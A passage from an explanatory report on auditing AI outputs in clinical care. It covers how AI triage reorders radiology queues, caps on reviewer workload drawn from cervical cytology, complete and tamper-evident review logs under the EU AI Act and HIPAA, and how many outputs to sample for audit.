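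The 2023 model covers one device and one disease, but the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices by late 2025. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to departments that use several devices at once. Its main scenarios involve brain scans that show a blocked large artery, which causes a stroke, or bleeding around the brain (subdural or subarachnoid haemorrhage). Each simulated device has the average accuracy of the FDA-cleared products of its type.

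In a department busy 80% of the time, a device that flagged only blocked arteries made patients with subdural bleeding wait up to 15 minutes longer when it was set to save artery patients the most time. When the researchers made the device flag more scans, the added wait grew to about 50 minutes. Artery patients also saved less time, because more false alarms were prioritized alongside them. Adding a second device for subdural bleeding removed most of the delay for those patients and barely lengthened the wait for artery patients.

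The delay then fell on patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which is also an emergency but had no device in this scenario. They waited substantially longer than they would have without any AI, and fared better only when the subdural device flagged their scans by mistake. A hospital that evaluated each device only on its target disease would conclude that both worked and miss the longer waits in this group.

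Departments also have to decide whether radiologists should interrupt the scan they are reading when another is flagged. Mastrianni and colleagues found that interrupting made both the time saved and the delays about a quarter larger than finishing the current scan first. They assumed that radiologists lose no time or accuracy when they return to an interrupted scan, which is probably too optimistic.

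Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test their model with several devices, although they report that the single-device version matched real-world data. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on fine details, though, because moving some cases forward must move others back. A clinic that lets AI order its review queue should therefore report turnaround separately for flagged and unflagged outputs. It can also protect the unflagged ones by moving any draft to the front once it has waited for a set time.

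### An AI-ordered worklist in Singapore

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worklist at Changi General Hospital. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays from a list that AI had sorted into critical, urgent, non-urgent and normal. This time they also had to accept or reject each of the AI's findings in a tool that turned the findings into a draft report.

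| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to report one X-ray | 2 min | 32 sec |
| Median time to report a normal X-ray | 2 min | 12 sec |
| Mean turnaround, all X-rays | 876 min | 82 min |
| Median turnaround, critical X-rays | 563 min | 19 min |
| Median turnaround, normal X-rays | 672 min | 64 min |

Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so these figures aren't patients' waiting times. They warn that they can't separate the effects of the sorting and the drafted reports, because they introduced both together. According to queueing theory, sorting alone can't make every group faster. Turnaround fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays, so most of the overall reduction must have come from something other than sorting. The sorting probably does explain why critical X-rays, which had no clear advantage in the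 first session, finished well ahead of normal ones in the second.

Faster reporting may not account for all of the remaining reduction either. If the radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132, which would take less than nine hours even at 4 minutes per X-ray. The mean turnaround of nearly 15 hours in the first session suggests they spent some of that time on other work. The first session also followed the department's live routine, while the second used a saved set of images. Every radiologist did the sessions in the same order, so familiarity with the X-rays could have helped in the second, despite the break. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the figures for that group are imprecise.

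The study did not assess accuracy, so it can't show whether 12 seconds is enough to check a normal chest X-ray. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases, which Sridharan and colleagues take as a sign of active oversight. This is evidence that the radiologists didn't simply accept everything, but it mostly concerns findings the AI had flagged. They added a missed finding in only 3% of cases, and nobody knows how many they should have added because the X-rays weren't read independently.

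The time savings may not carry over to other settings. Sridharan and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance with chest X-rays did not significantly change efficiency, and another in which AI-assisted detection on prostate MRI scans slowed the process.

### Limits on how much one reviewer can check

A clinic can also protect careful review by capping how many outputs one person checks in a day. The best-known precedent is in cervical cytology, where cytotechnologists search slides of cells for signs of cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some US laboratories gave staff incentives to rush. A federal law followed in 1988, and its regulations limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), an article in a magazine for pathologists, describes how the limit has worked.

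The 100-slide limit depends on hours worked, so someone who screens slides for four hours may examine only 50. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener. Under the regulation, as quoted by Roberson (2012) in a comment to a federal advisory committee, this limit is based on the person's performance, and the laboratory must reassess it at least every six months. The quoted text also forbids laboratories to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. Some states are stricter. Proposed New York standards published by the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, include a limit of 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours.

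Cytology regulators also had to decide how to count work that a machine has partly done. From 2003, the FDA approved devices that select the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal and show only those to the screener. It initially allowed up to 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count the slides. Gagnon (2012) describes the method that the FDA and the Medicare agency CMS then agreed on. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the machine's selection, as one if the screener examines the whole slide manually, and as one and a half if the screener does both. The total must not exceed 100 a day.

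This counting rule would suit AI review well. Reading a drafted message is less work for a physician than reading it and then going through the chart, and a cap that counted both as one review would reward physicians for skipping the chart. But the rule also makes a slide count three times as much when the screener finds something suspicious, and one inspector told Paxton that some people in the field think this penalises screeners for finding abnormalities.

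Enforcement has fallen short of the rule. The same inspector, Robert Bredt, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had their personal limit set at the maximum, so laboratories rarely used the individual assessment to set a lower one. He had never seen a laboratory discover for itself that someone had screened too many slides. The forms made it easy to see whether a person had screened more than 100 slides, but not whether they had worked enough hours to justify the number. When a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide from that day.

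The limit of 100 slides a day has little scientific basis. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the original limits were "decided upon without any scientific backing". She still considered them one of the main reasons that quality had improved since 1988, when some staff had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Her judgement is informed but hard to verify, because the limits were introduced alongside other reforms, such as reviews of past slides.

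In the earlier example, three reviewers sharing 40 drafts an hour would each check about 107 in an eight-hour day, and five would each check 64. A clinic can't use the cytology limit to decide which of these workloads is safe, because checking a message is a different task from screening a slide. It has to find its own limit by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch at different workloads. Birdsong (2012) presented a similar view from cytology societies, that limits for automated imaging should depend on how workload affects sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides that screeners detect.

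The evidence on fatigue is weaker than the rules might suggest. The FDA has warned that exceeding the maximum workload makes users of the semi-automated devices less able to detect cancerous and precancerous changes. Moriarty said that studies had found that sensitivity fell as volume rose, and attributed this to the time available for each slide. That is an effect of haste rather than fatigue, though either could cause a screener to miss abnormal cells on the ninetieth slide. Paxton also reports that some laboratory directors think 100 slides is too many for anyone, while others believe that screeners get into a rhythm and may do better at higher volumes.

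Reviewers who miss errors because they are rushed need more time per output, while those who miss errors because they are tired need shorter shifts or more breaks. Neither the FDA models nor the Singapore study measured fatigue. A clinic could look for an effect of fatigue by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift among reviews that took about the same time, if its log records who did each review and when it started and ended.

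## Keeping a complete record of outputs and reviews

A clinic has to log each step of every review to calculate turnaround or to compare a reviewer's catch rate early and late in a shift. An ordinary patient record may not be enough, since it can contain only the reply the patient received, without the AI's draft or the name of the physician who approved it.

### What one record contains

A complete record lets an auditor who wasn't there reconstruct what the AI produced, what the reviewer did and what reached the patient. For the ibuprofen message, it might look like this:

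| Entry | In the ibuprofen example | Question an auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and encounter link | The woman's chart and her portal message | Whose care did the output affect? |
| Input, or a reference to it | Her question and the chart data the model received | Did the model have the kidney diagnosis? |
| Model and prompt version | The versions in use that morning | Did the errors begin with an update? |
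| Output as first shown | The draft approving ibuprofen | Was the AI wrong before anyone edited its text? |
| Time shown | 9.02 | When did the turnaround clock start? |
| Reviewer | The physician's own login | Who decided, and were they qualified to? |
| Time opened | 9.31 | How much of the turnaround was waiting? |
| Decision and its time | Accepted at 9.32 | Did the reviewer intervene, and within the target? |
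| Reason | Not required for an acceptance | Why did the reviewer change or reject a draft? |
| Final version | Identical to the draft | What did the patient read? |
| Release time | 9.32 | Did the review come before release? |
| Later correction | None before the audit | Did anyone fix the error and tell the patient? |

Turnaround can be measured from the time a draft is shown only if the software displays drafts as soon as they are ready. If the software holds drafts back first, the record needs both the time each draft was ready and the time it was shown. The prompt needs its own version number because a vendor can change a model's standing instructions without changing the model.

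Auditors need the input because a wrong output can look sensible by itself. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, in which an AI scribe (software that writes up consultations) turned the result "null demyelination" into "demyelination", a type of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The patient was then told they had it.

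A clinic can store a reference to the input instead of a copy, but the reference has to lead to the chart as it stood when the model ran. If a colleague adds kidney disease to the woman's chart at noon, an auditor who follows a link to the current chart will wrongly conclude that the model's input included the diagnosis at 9.02.

The clinic should decide in advance which entries each type of output requires. Asking physicians for a written reason for every draft they accept would slow the queue and probably produce a lot of copied text. For outputs that skip review by design, such as the AI-cleared prostate scans that Shojaei and colleagues discuss, the record should read "no review planned", because a blank could also mean that the software lost the review.

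### Why the draft and the final version both matter

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. His general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis around that time, but the AI-generated summary in his record described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

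The practice required a person to check each summary. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that the staff member responsible had spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The error therefore entered the patient's record.

Nolan reviewed the man's records, so the false summary is well documented. The explanation of how it got into them is less well supported because it rests on Noble's statement, and Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. Nolan reasonably presumes that the summary led to the screening invitation but doesn't prove it.

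If a practice keeps only the final version of a summary, an auditor who finds a false diagnosis can't tell whether the AI invented it or a member of staff typed it. In London, the auditor could tell only because the summary happened to include a line attributing it to "Annie AI". If a practice keeps only the draft and a note that someone reviewed it, the auditor may assume that the reviewer corrected it. An auditor with both versions can check whether the text changed. If the reviewer chose "change" but the versions are identical, software could detect the contradiction and warn the reviewer before filing the summary.

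Without a recorded decision or an automatic copy of the unsaved edits, this case would look the same as one in which the reviewer noticed nothing. The difference matters because a reviewer who misses errors may need training or more time, while one who loses corrections needs better software.

### Calculating completeness

Record completeness is the share of all generated outputs that have every required entry. Suppose a vendor's system generates 10,000 outputs for a hospital in a month. The hospital's own log contains the 9,600 it can match to a patient record, and 8,700 of those have every required entry. Completeness is 8,700 ÷ 10,000, or 87%. If the hospital counted only the outputs in its log, it would leave out the 400 unmatched ones and report 8,700 ÷ 9,600, or 90.6%.

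Losing more records can raise the hospital's own completeness figure. If the software also lost the 900 partly complete records, that figure would rise to 100% (8,700 ÷ 8,700), but true completeness would still be 87%.

The denominator therefore has to come from a system that doesn't write the log. The obvious source is the vendor's count of outputs, and invoices may provide another if the vendor charges per output. The vendor's count can also be wrong, for example if it includes test runs or counts a repeated request twice. The hospital should match the vendor's records to the log one output at a time, using an identifier that the AI system assigns to each output. Comparing totals isn't enough, because 50 missing outputs and 50 duplicates would cancel out.

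### How gaps and errors arise

Some software saves each edit over the previous text. By the time the physician presses "accept", the AI's original wording is gone, and nobody can tell its mistakes from the reviewer's. The clinic can prevent this by having the software save a separate copy of the draft before anyone can edit it.

Shared logins cause errors that are harder to spot than missing entries. If a nurse answers messages on a computer where a physician is still logged in, the record lists the physician as the reviewer.

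The AI system and the patient record may run on different servers whose clocks show different times. If the AI server's clock is five minutes fast, a review that took 63 minutes appears to have taken 58 and meets a 60-minute target. A review that took two minutes appears to have finished three minutes before the draft was created. A clinic can search daily for negative times like this as a warning that the clocks differ. Setting both clocks from the same time source prevents most of these errors.

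During an outage, clinicians may review outputs on paper or by phone and enter the details afterwards. Each late entry should record both when the review happened and when it was entered. Without the review time, a prompt review during a four-hour outage could look hours late. The entry time lets an auditor see that the entry may depend on somebody's memory.

A hospital and its vendor can't count outputs from tools they don't know about. Nolan reports that NHS England warned general practices and hospitals in June 2025 about unapproved AI software, including tools that transcribe consultations. Wes Streeting, as health secretary, said he had heard "anecdotally down the pub" that some clinicians were using such tools before their employers had caught up. That is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but text pasted from a public chatbot into a chart looks like a note written by a person.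 Any figure for how complete the record is should therefore name the tools it covers.

Gaps may also be more common in the riskiest cases. Staff may phone a colleague about a worrying alert instead of using the review screen, or skip entries when the department is busiest. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 outputs are high-risk and account for 300 of the 1,300 incomplete or missing records. Completeness is then 40% for high-risk outputs and 89% for the rest, although it is 87% overall. An audit sample drawn only from complete records would include too few high-risk cases, so the hospital should report completeness for each risk group.

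### Accuracy and protection from tampering

Completeness measures only whether entries exist and link together. An entry can be complete even if a nurse's review is recorded under a physician's login or the review time is wrong. To estimate accuracy, a clinic has to compare a sample of entries with other evidence, such as the staff rota, phone records or the message in the patient's portal.

Someone could also falsify an accurate entry later. A manager who wants to meet the turnaround target might change a decision time from 10.40 to 9.58, and the record would still be complete. The clinic can make this harder by using storage that lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. A correction then appears as a new entry beside the old one.

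A clinic can also link the entries mathematically. For each entry, the software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The clinic needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it, because otherwise they could recalculate the whole chain. These methods also preserve errors, such as an entry at 9.32 that names the wrong reviewer.

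### Logging duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act divides logging duties between the provider of a high-risk system and the hospital that deploys it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring by the deployer.

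Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty (European Commission). Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the oversight duties.

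None of the three articles lists what a medical log must contain. Article 12 has such a list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, says the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose should determine what to record. On a plain reading, a diagnostic system might comply without logging who reviewed its outputs.

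*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues against such a narrow reading. It points out that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. It concludes that logs that leave out roles, delegation and oversight are not enough to comply in high-risk work. Regulators haven't settled the point, since the duty doesn't apply yet, but the practical argument is strong. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, when they should intervene and how they escalate a problem.

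The phrase "under their control" matters when the AI runs on another organisation's servers. In the case study by Shojaei and colleagues, a hosting platform receives the scans and returns the results. The platform might then have the log of the model version while the hospital has the log of the radiologist's decision, so neither could reconstruct a case alone. A hospital should secure access to the vendor's logs in the contract. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of the offending party's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

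Some tools may be exempt from these duties, since Taylor Wessing notes that certain Class I medical devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may fall outside the high-risk rules. Annie, the tool in the London case, was registered as Class I in Britain, where the EU Act doesn't apply. A similar tool in the EU might have no logging duty under the Act if it also qualified as Class I there. The rules for higher-class devices could also change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

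In the United States, most hospitals and clinics must already follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule's audit-control standard requires them to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information. Another standard requires a unique identifier for each user, which makes shared logins hard to justify.

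The Security Rule predates generative AI and doesn't mention drafts, prompts or model versions. A clinic could log everyone who opened the woman's chart and still have no copy of the ibuprofen draft. The rule requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but it sets no explicit period for raw activity logs.

### Labelling AI content in health data

HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, is working on a way for systems to pass on some of this information. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide for software that uses FHIR, HL7's format for health data. The current build requires a label on every item that AI has produced or altered, even if the AI changed only one field. An earlier draft only recommended labels. The label is a short code that doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

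More detail can go into a separate provenance record, which may include the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the system received, the time, and the person who verified the output. HL7 makes this record optional, so a missing record doesn't mean AI wasn't used. The listed details don't include when the reviewer opened a draft or why they changed it, so a clinic that adopts the guide would still have to log these separately.

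As HL7 explains, the guide relies on the system that produces the data to declare that AI was involved. It provides no way to detect AI content, so text pasted from a public chatbot could arrive without a label. The current build is also not an authorised publication. Even so, if the diabetes diagnosis in the London case had reached the screening service with a label, and the service's software had displayed it, staff might have checked the diagnosis before inviting the man.

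### How long to keep the record

Six months would be long enough for the clinic in the ibuprofen example, which audits messages after three months. It may be too short for a patient who discovers a false diagnosis years later. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning retention. But the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, doesn't allow organisations to keep identifiable personal data longer than necessary for its purpose. A hospital that wants to keep logs for several years therefore needs a specific reason, such as handling complaints.

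Each extra copy of a patient's data is another chance for someone to steal or misuse it. HL7 warns that prompts may contain sensitive patient information and need protection. The log also contains information about staff, including how quickly each physician works, so a clinic should limit who can see it and for what purpose.

Storage costs depend mostly on the type of input. If the prompt, draft, final version and other entries for one message take up 50 kilobytes, 10,000 messages take up half a gigabyte, which costs very little to store. Copies of 10,000 scans of 200 megabytes each would take up two terabytes. For imaging, storing a reference to the original scan makes more sense, provided the hospital keeps the scan for at least as long as the log.

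HL7 suggested in an earlier draft that recording the whole process, including automated checks and any other software the AI used, might not be justified after a model's initial use. It seems reasonable to stop recording intermediate steps at that point, but not the reviewer's decision, which takes almost no space to store and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Audio recordings of consultations are the hardest case because they are large and often intimate, but may be the only full evidence of what the patient said to a clinician using an AI scribe. A clinic could keep each recording until the audit for that period is over, then delete it and retain the draft and final notes. It would need to keep recordings linked to a complaint or correction for longer. Once a recording is deleted, an auditor may have no way to tell that the scribe left out a word.

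## Deciding how many outputs to audit, and which

A complete log may contain thousands of records, and auditors will only have time to read a small share of them. What they can find depends mostly on how many outputs they read and how they choose them. A policy of auditing a fixed percentage, such as one output in ten, doesn't specify the number of outputs or how to select them.

### Why a percentage isn't enough

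Audit coverage of 10% means reading 30 notes at a clinic with 300 visit notes, and 3,000 at a hospital with 30,000. If one note in 50 contains an error, the clinic has only a 45% chance of seeing even one of these errors, while the hospital should find about 60.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

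| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 100 outputs | Chance in 200 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 2,995 |

A sample of 100 outputs will usually reveal a common error but will probably miss a rare one. At 10 minutes per output, an auditor would need about 500 hours to check 2,995 outputs, which is one reason to consider having software screen every output.

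The total number of outputs hardly affects these figures unless the sample is a large share of it. At the same error rate, auditing 200 messages out of 8,000 gives almost the same chance of finding an error as auditing 200 out of 80,000. But if five of 500 outputs are wrong, auditors need to check about 225 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, instead of the 299 in the table.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that auditors recognise every error they read. A faulty update could put most of a quarter's errors into one week, so the sample should cover the whole quarter. The assumption about auditors is often badly wrong, as the evidence below from cytology laboratories shows.

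The clinic also can't tell from one error how common errors are. Four errors in 200 outputs suggest a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many outputs.

### What a clean audit can establish

Suppose auditors check 250 outputs and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss errors by luck. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, the clinic can look for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

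- (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05
- 250 × *p* ≈ 3, because for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and that of 0.05 is close to −3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 250 clean outputs, the rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 wrong outputs a month for a service that produces 10,000. A clinic that plans to relax its review at that point should first decide whether it could accept that many errors.

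The rule applies separately to each group of outputs. If auditors find no errors in 250 prescription renewals, but only 10 of those were for blood thinners, the error rate for blood thinners could still be about 26%. (For samples this small, the exact formula gives a lower figure than 3 ÷ *n*.) A clinic can also use the rule in reverse to decide how many outputs to audit. If its physicians would tolerate an error rate of 0.5% in messages about medicines, auditors need to check about 600 such messages and find no errors before claiming that the clinic meets that limit.

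### Choosing and weighting the sample

Auditors can choose outputs in several ways, which suit different purposes:

| Sample | How auditors choose outputs | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every output has the same chance | Estimating the overall error rate | Includes few outputs from small, risky groups |
| Stratified | At random within each risk group | Estimating a rate for each group | Gives a false overall rate without weighting |
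| Risk-targeted | The outputs most likely to be wrong or harmful | Finding errors to fix | Can't give an overall rate |
| Complaint-triggered | Cases where someone reported a problem | Learning how a serious error happened | Leaves out errors that nobody noticed |

The hospital in the previous section's example produced 10,000 outputs in a month, 500 of them high-risk. A random sample of 400 would have included only about 20 high-risk outputs, so the hospital drew 200 from the high-risk group and 200 from the low-risk group. Its auditors found 16 errors in the high-risk sample and two in the low-risk sample.

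Pooling the samples gives 18 errors in 400 outputs, or 4.5%. This figure is misleading because high-risk outputs make up half of the sample but only 5% of the hospital's total. To correct it, the hospital applies each group's error rate to the size of that group:

- High-risk: 16 ÷ 200 = 8%, and 8% of 500 is 40 errors.
- Low-risk: 2 ÷ 200 = 1%, and 1% of 9,500 is 95 errors.
- Overall: 135 ÷ 10,000 = 1.35%.

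About 70% of the estimated errors are in the low-risk group, although each output there is far less likely to be wrong. An audit of high-risk outputs alone would have missed them. The low-risk estimate is very uncertain, since two errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. That range is equivalent to about 12 to 340 errors a month. If the hospital mainly wants a more precise estimate of the overall error rate, it should put most of its extra auditing into the low-risk group. If it is more worried about severe harm, it may prefer to spend the time on high-risk outputs.

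The hospital also has to decide what counts as high-risk before it draws the sample. Laboratories differ on this even in a mature field like cervical screening. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports a survey of US-accredited and other laboratories that choose cervical smears for a second review. Of 492 laboratories, 78.5% counted untreated abnormal cells in the previous year as a sign of high risk, and 67.3% counted an abnormal biopsy.

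### Errors that nobody flagged

The easiest outputs to audit are those that someone has already questioned, such as drafts that a physician changed, but auditing only these can make poor review look perfect. In the clinic from the first section, a model drafts 1,000 messages, 40 contain an important error and physicians correct 10 of the 40. Suppose they change 60 drafts in total. An audit of those 60 will find the 10 errors that physicians corrected but miss the other 30, which are in the 940 drafts they accepted.

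If auditors also read 200 randomly chosen accepted drafts, they should find about six errors. Across all 940 accepted drafts, that rate implies about 28 missed errors (6 ÷ 200 × 940). Physicians caught 10, so the estimated catch rate is roughly 10 ÷ 38, or 26%, close to the true 25%.

The same bias arises when auditors check only the cases that triggered an AI alert. The commercial sepsis model described earlier raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. An audit of only its alerts would have found many false alarms but none of these patients. Hospitals therefore need to sample patients without alerts too. For the prostate MRI system that Shojaei and colleagues analyse, this would mean sampling the scans that the AI cleared and no radiologist saw.

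If missed cases are very rare, a random sample may contain none, and auditors can work backwards from later diagnoses instead. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, did this for cervical screening in Poland, matching screening records with the national cancer registry to find smears that laboratories had reported as negative up to 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. A hospital could list all patients who left with a diagnosis of sepsis and check how many never had an AI alert. This would probably undercount the AI's misses, because an alert prompts doctors to test for sepsis, while a patient without one may never receive the diagnosis.

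How outputs are selected for audit can greatly change the error rate found. A review from the 1990s, CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, found published false-negative rates for smear laboratories from under 1% to 93%. In one study, rescreening a random sample of 2,124 negative smears showed that 0.2% were abnormal. In another, the figure was 94%, based on 17 smears from patients later diagnosed with cancer or a severe precancerous change.

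The CDC review also found that some studies had reported the percentage of negative smears that were really abnormal as the percentage of abnormal smears that the laboratory missed. A clinic could easily make the same mistake. The 30 missed errors in the example are 3% of the accepted drafts but 75% of all errors, so an audit report needs to state which percentage it gives.

### When a confidence score decides what reviewers see

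Some systems send an output to a person only if the software's confidence score falls below a threshold. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much such a rule depends on technical choices. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics in eight configurations, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Some configurations included examples in the prompt, for instance, and others had the model write out its reasoning first.

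All eight had similar accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 would have sent anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs to reviewers.

In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and 83.6% of the unflagged labels were correct. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and the unflagged labels were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). A perfect reviewer reviewing only the flagged outputs could therefore have corrected about two-thirds of the wrong labels in the default configuration, but at most 3% when the model reasoned step by step.

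The extreme result may come partly from how the study extracted the score. Yorke took it from a selected position in the model's text, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first, so the score might not represent confidence in the final label. The study also covers only one non-clinical task and involved no reviewers. A hospital can't use it to estimate how many clinical outputs a threshold would flag, but it does show that a policy of "a clinician reviews uncertain outputs" doesn't by itself determine how many outputs clinicians review. Auditors should sample from above the threshold as well as below it, and repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the score calculation.

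### Rescreening 10% of negative smears

The US law that led to the daily limit on slides also led to a rule that laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears their screeners read as negative. Laboratories choose the smears partly at random but must include some from women at higher risk, and screeners shouldn't know beforehand which slides will be re-examined. New York's standards apply the 10% to each screener separately, so a laboratory can't leave any screener out of the audit (Wadsworth Center, 2016).

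This rule directs laboratories to the right smears, since missed cancers are among those that screeners passed, but the results have been poor. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial with 25,124 slides. When even mildly abnormal cells were counted, rescreeners missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. They found 11 missed cases, which lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1%. One likely reason is that the abnormal smears left after a first screening are the hardest to recognise, and are so rare that a second reader expects to find none.

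Poor rescreening also makes the first screening look better than it is. Suppose screeners find 80 of 100 abnormal smears, and a second reader rechecks all the negatives and finds six of the 20 they missed. The laboratory will calculate its sensitivity as 80 ÷ 86, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) states that most US laboratories reported sensitivities well above 95% based on rescreening, while large blinded studies found about 80%.

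McGill University Health Center in Montreal measured its checkers too. One screener took a quick look at every routine smear, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, before another screened it fully. The laboratory could then calculate what share of the abnormal smears found by full screening the quick look had also caught. If that share were half, the laboratory would double its count of abnormal smears missed by full screening. With this correction, the sensitivity of full screening across 51,792 smears was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

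The same study tested whether a laboratory could judge screeners more easily by the share of smears they called abnormal. This share correlated strongly with sensitivity in the first period (0.83 across 11 screeners), but much less in the second (0.28), and not at all in a group selected to have an overall sensitivity of 95%. The numbers are small, and selecting mostly good screeners would weaken any correlation. Still, a clinic shouldn't assume that physicians who override more AI drafts are catching more errors.

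Other ways of choosing smears find more errors than the 10% rule. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three methods on 6,135 smears over a year:

| Method | Missed cases found | Time, relative to 10% random review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of a random 10% of negatives | 7 | 1 |
| Full review of negatives from higher-risk women | 32 | 2 |
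| Quick look at every smear before full screening | 132 | 2 |

For the same amount of time, the quick look therefore found about nine times as many missed cases as random review. Some of this gap was unavoidable even with flawless reviewers, because a random tenth of the negatives would contain only about 13 of those 132 cases. The UK chose to check many slides quickly rather than a few thoroughly. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, describes a recommendation to rescreen all negative and inadequate slides for 60 seconds each, because this was as good at preventing missed cases as full rescreening of 10%.

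A quick look may work less well for AI messages than for slides, where abnormal cells are visible. The error in the ibuprofen draft became apparent only when someone opened the chart. Selecting outputs by risk doesn't always help either. Narkcham and Thrall (2021), in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, concluded that rescreening these tests, which once seemed promising, finds little now that laboratories can identify the specific type of the virus.

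In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) object to the 10% rescreening rule on ethical grounds, asking why only 10% of women should receive this level of care. The objection is strong if rescreening is meant to protect patients, because the other 90% get no protection from it. It is much weaker if the purpose is to estimate how many errors the laboratory makes, since a sample is enough for that. A clinic that audits 2.5% of its messages should be clear that the audit measures how well its safeguards work, and that it needs something other than the audit to protect patients.

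### Random peer review in radiology

Radiologists have also checked samples of one another's work for many years. *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes RADPEER, an American College of Radiology (ACR) programme in which a radiologist who compares a new scan with a patient's previous one scores the earlier report from 1 to 4. This adds little work, but the radiologist sees the colleague's conclusion before scoring it. The score also measures agreement rather than accuracy. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* calls agreement an accepted substitute, because following every patient until the true diagnosis is clear would cost too much.

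Random review appears to find few serious errors, according to a study by Itri and colleagues described in Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*. Random review of nearly 1,700 cases found 44 minor discrepancies and no significant or major ones. A separate process collected 190 cases in which someone had noticed a possible error. Of these, 94 were significant errors and 36 were major.

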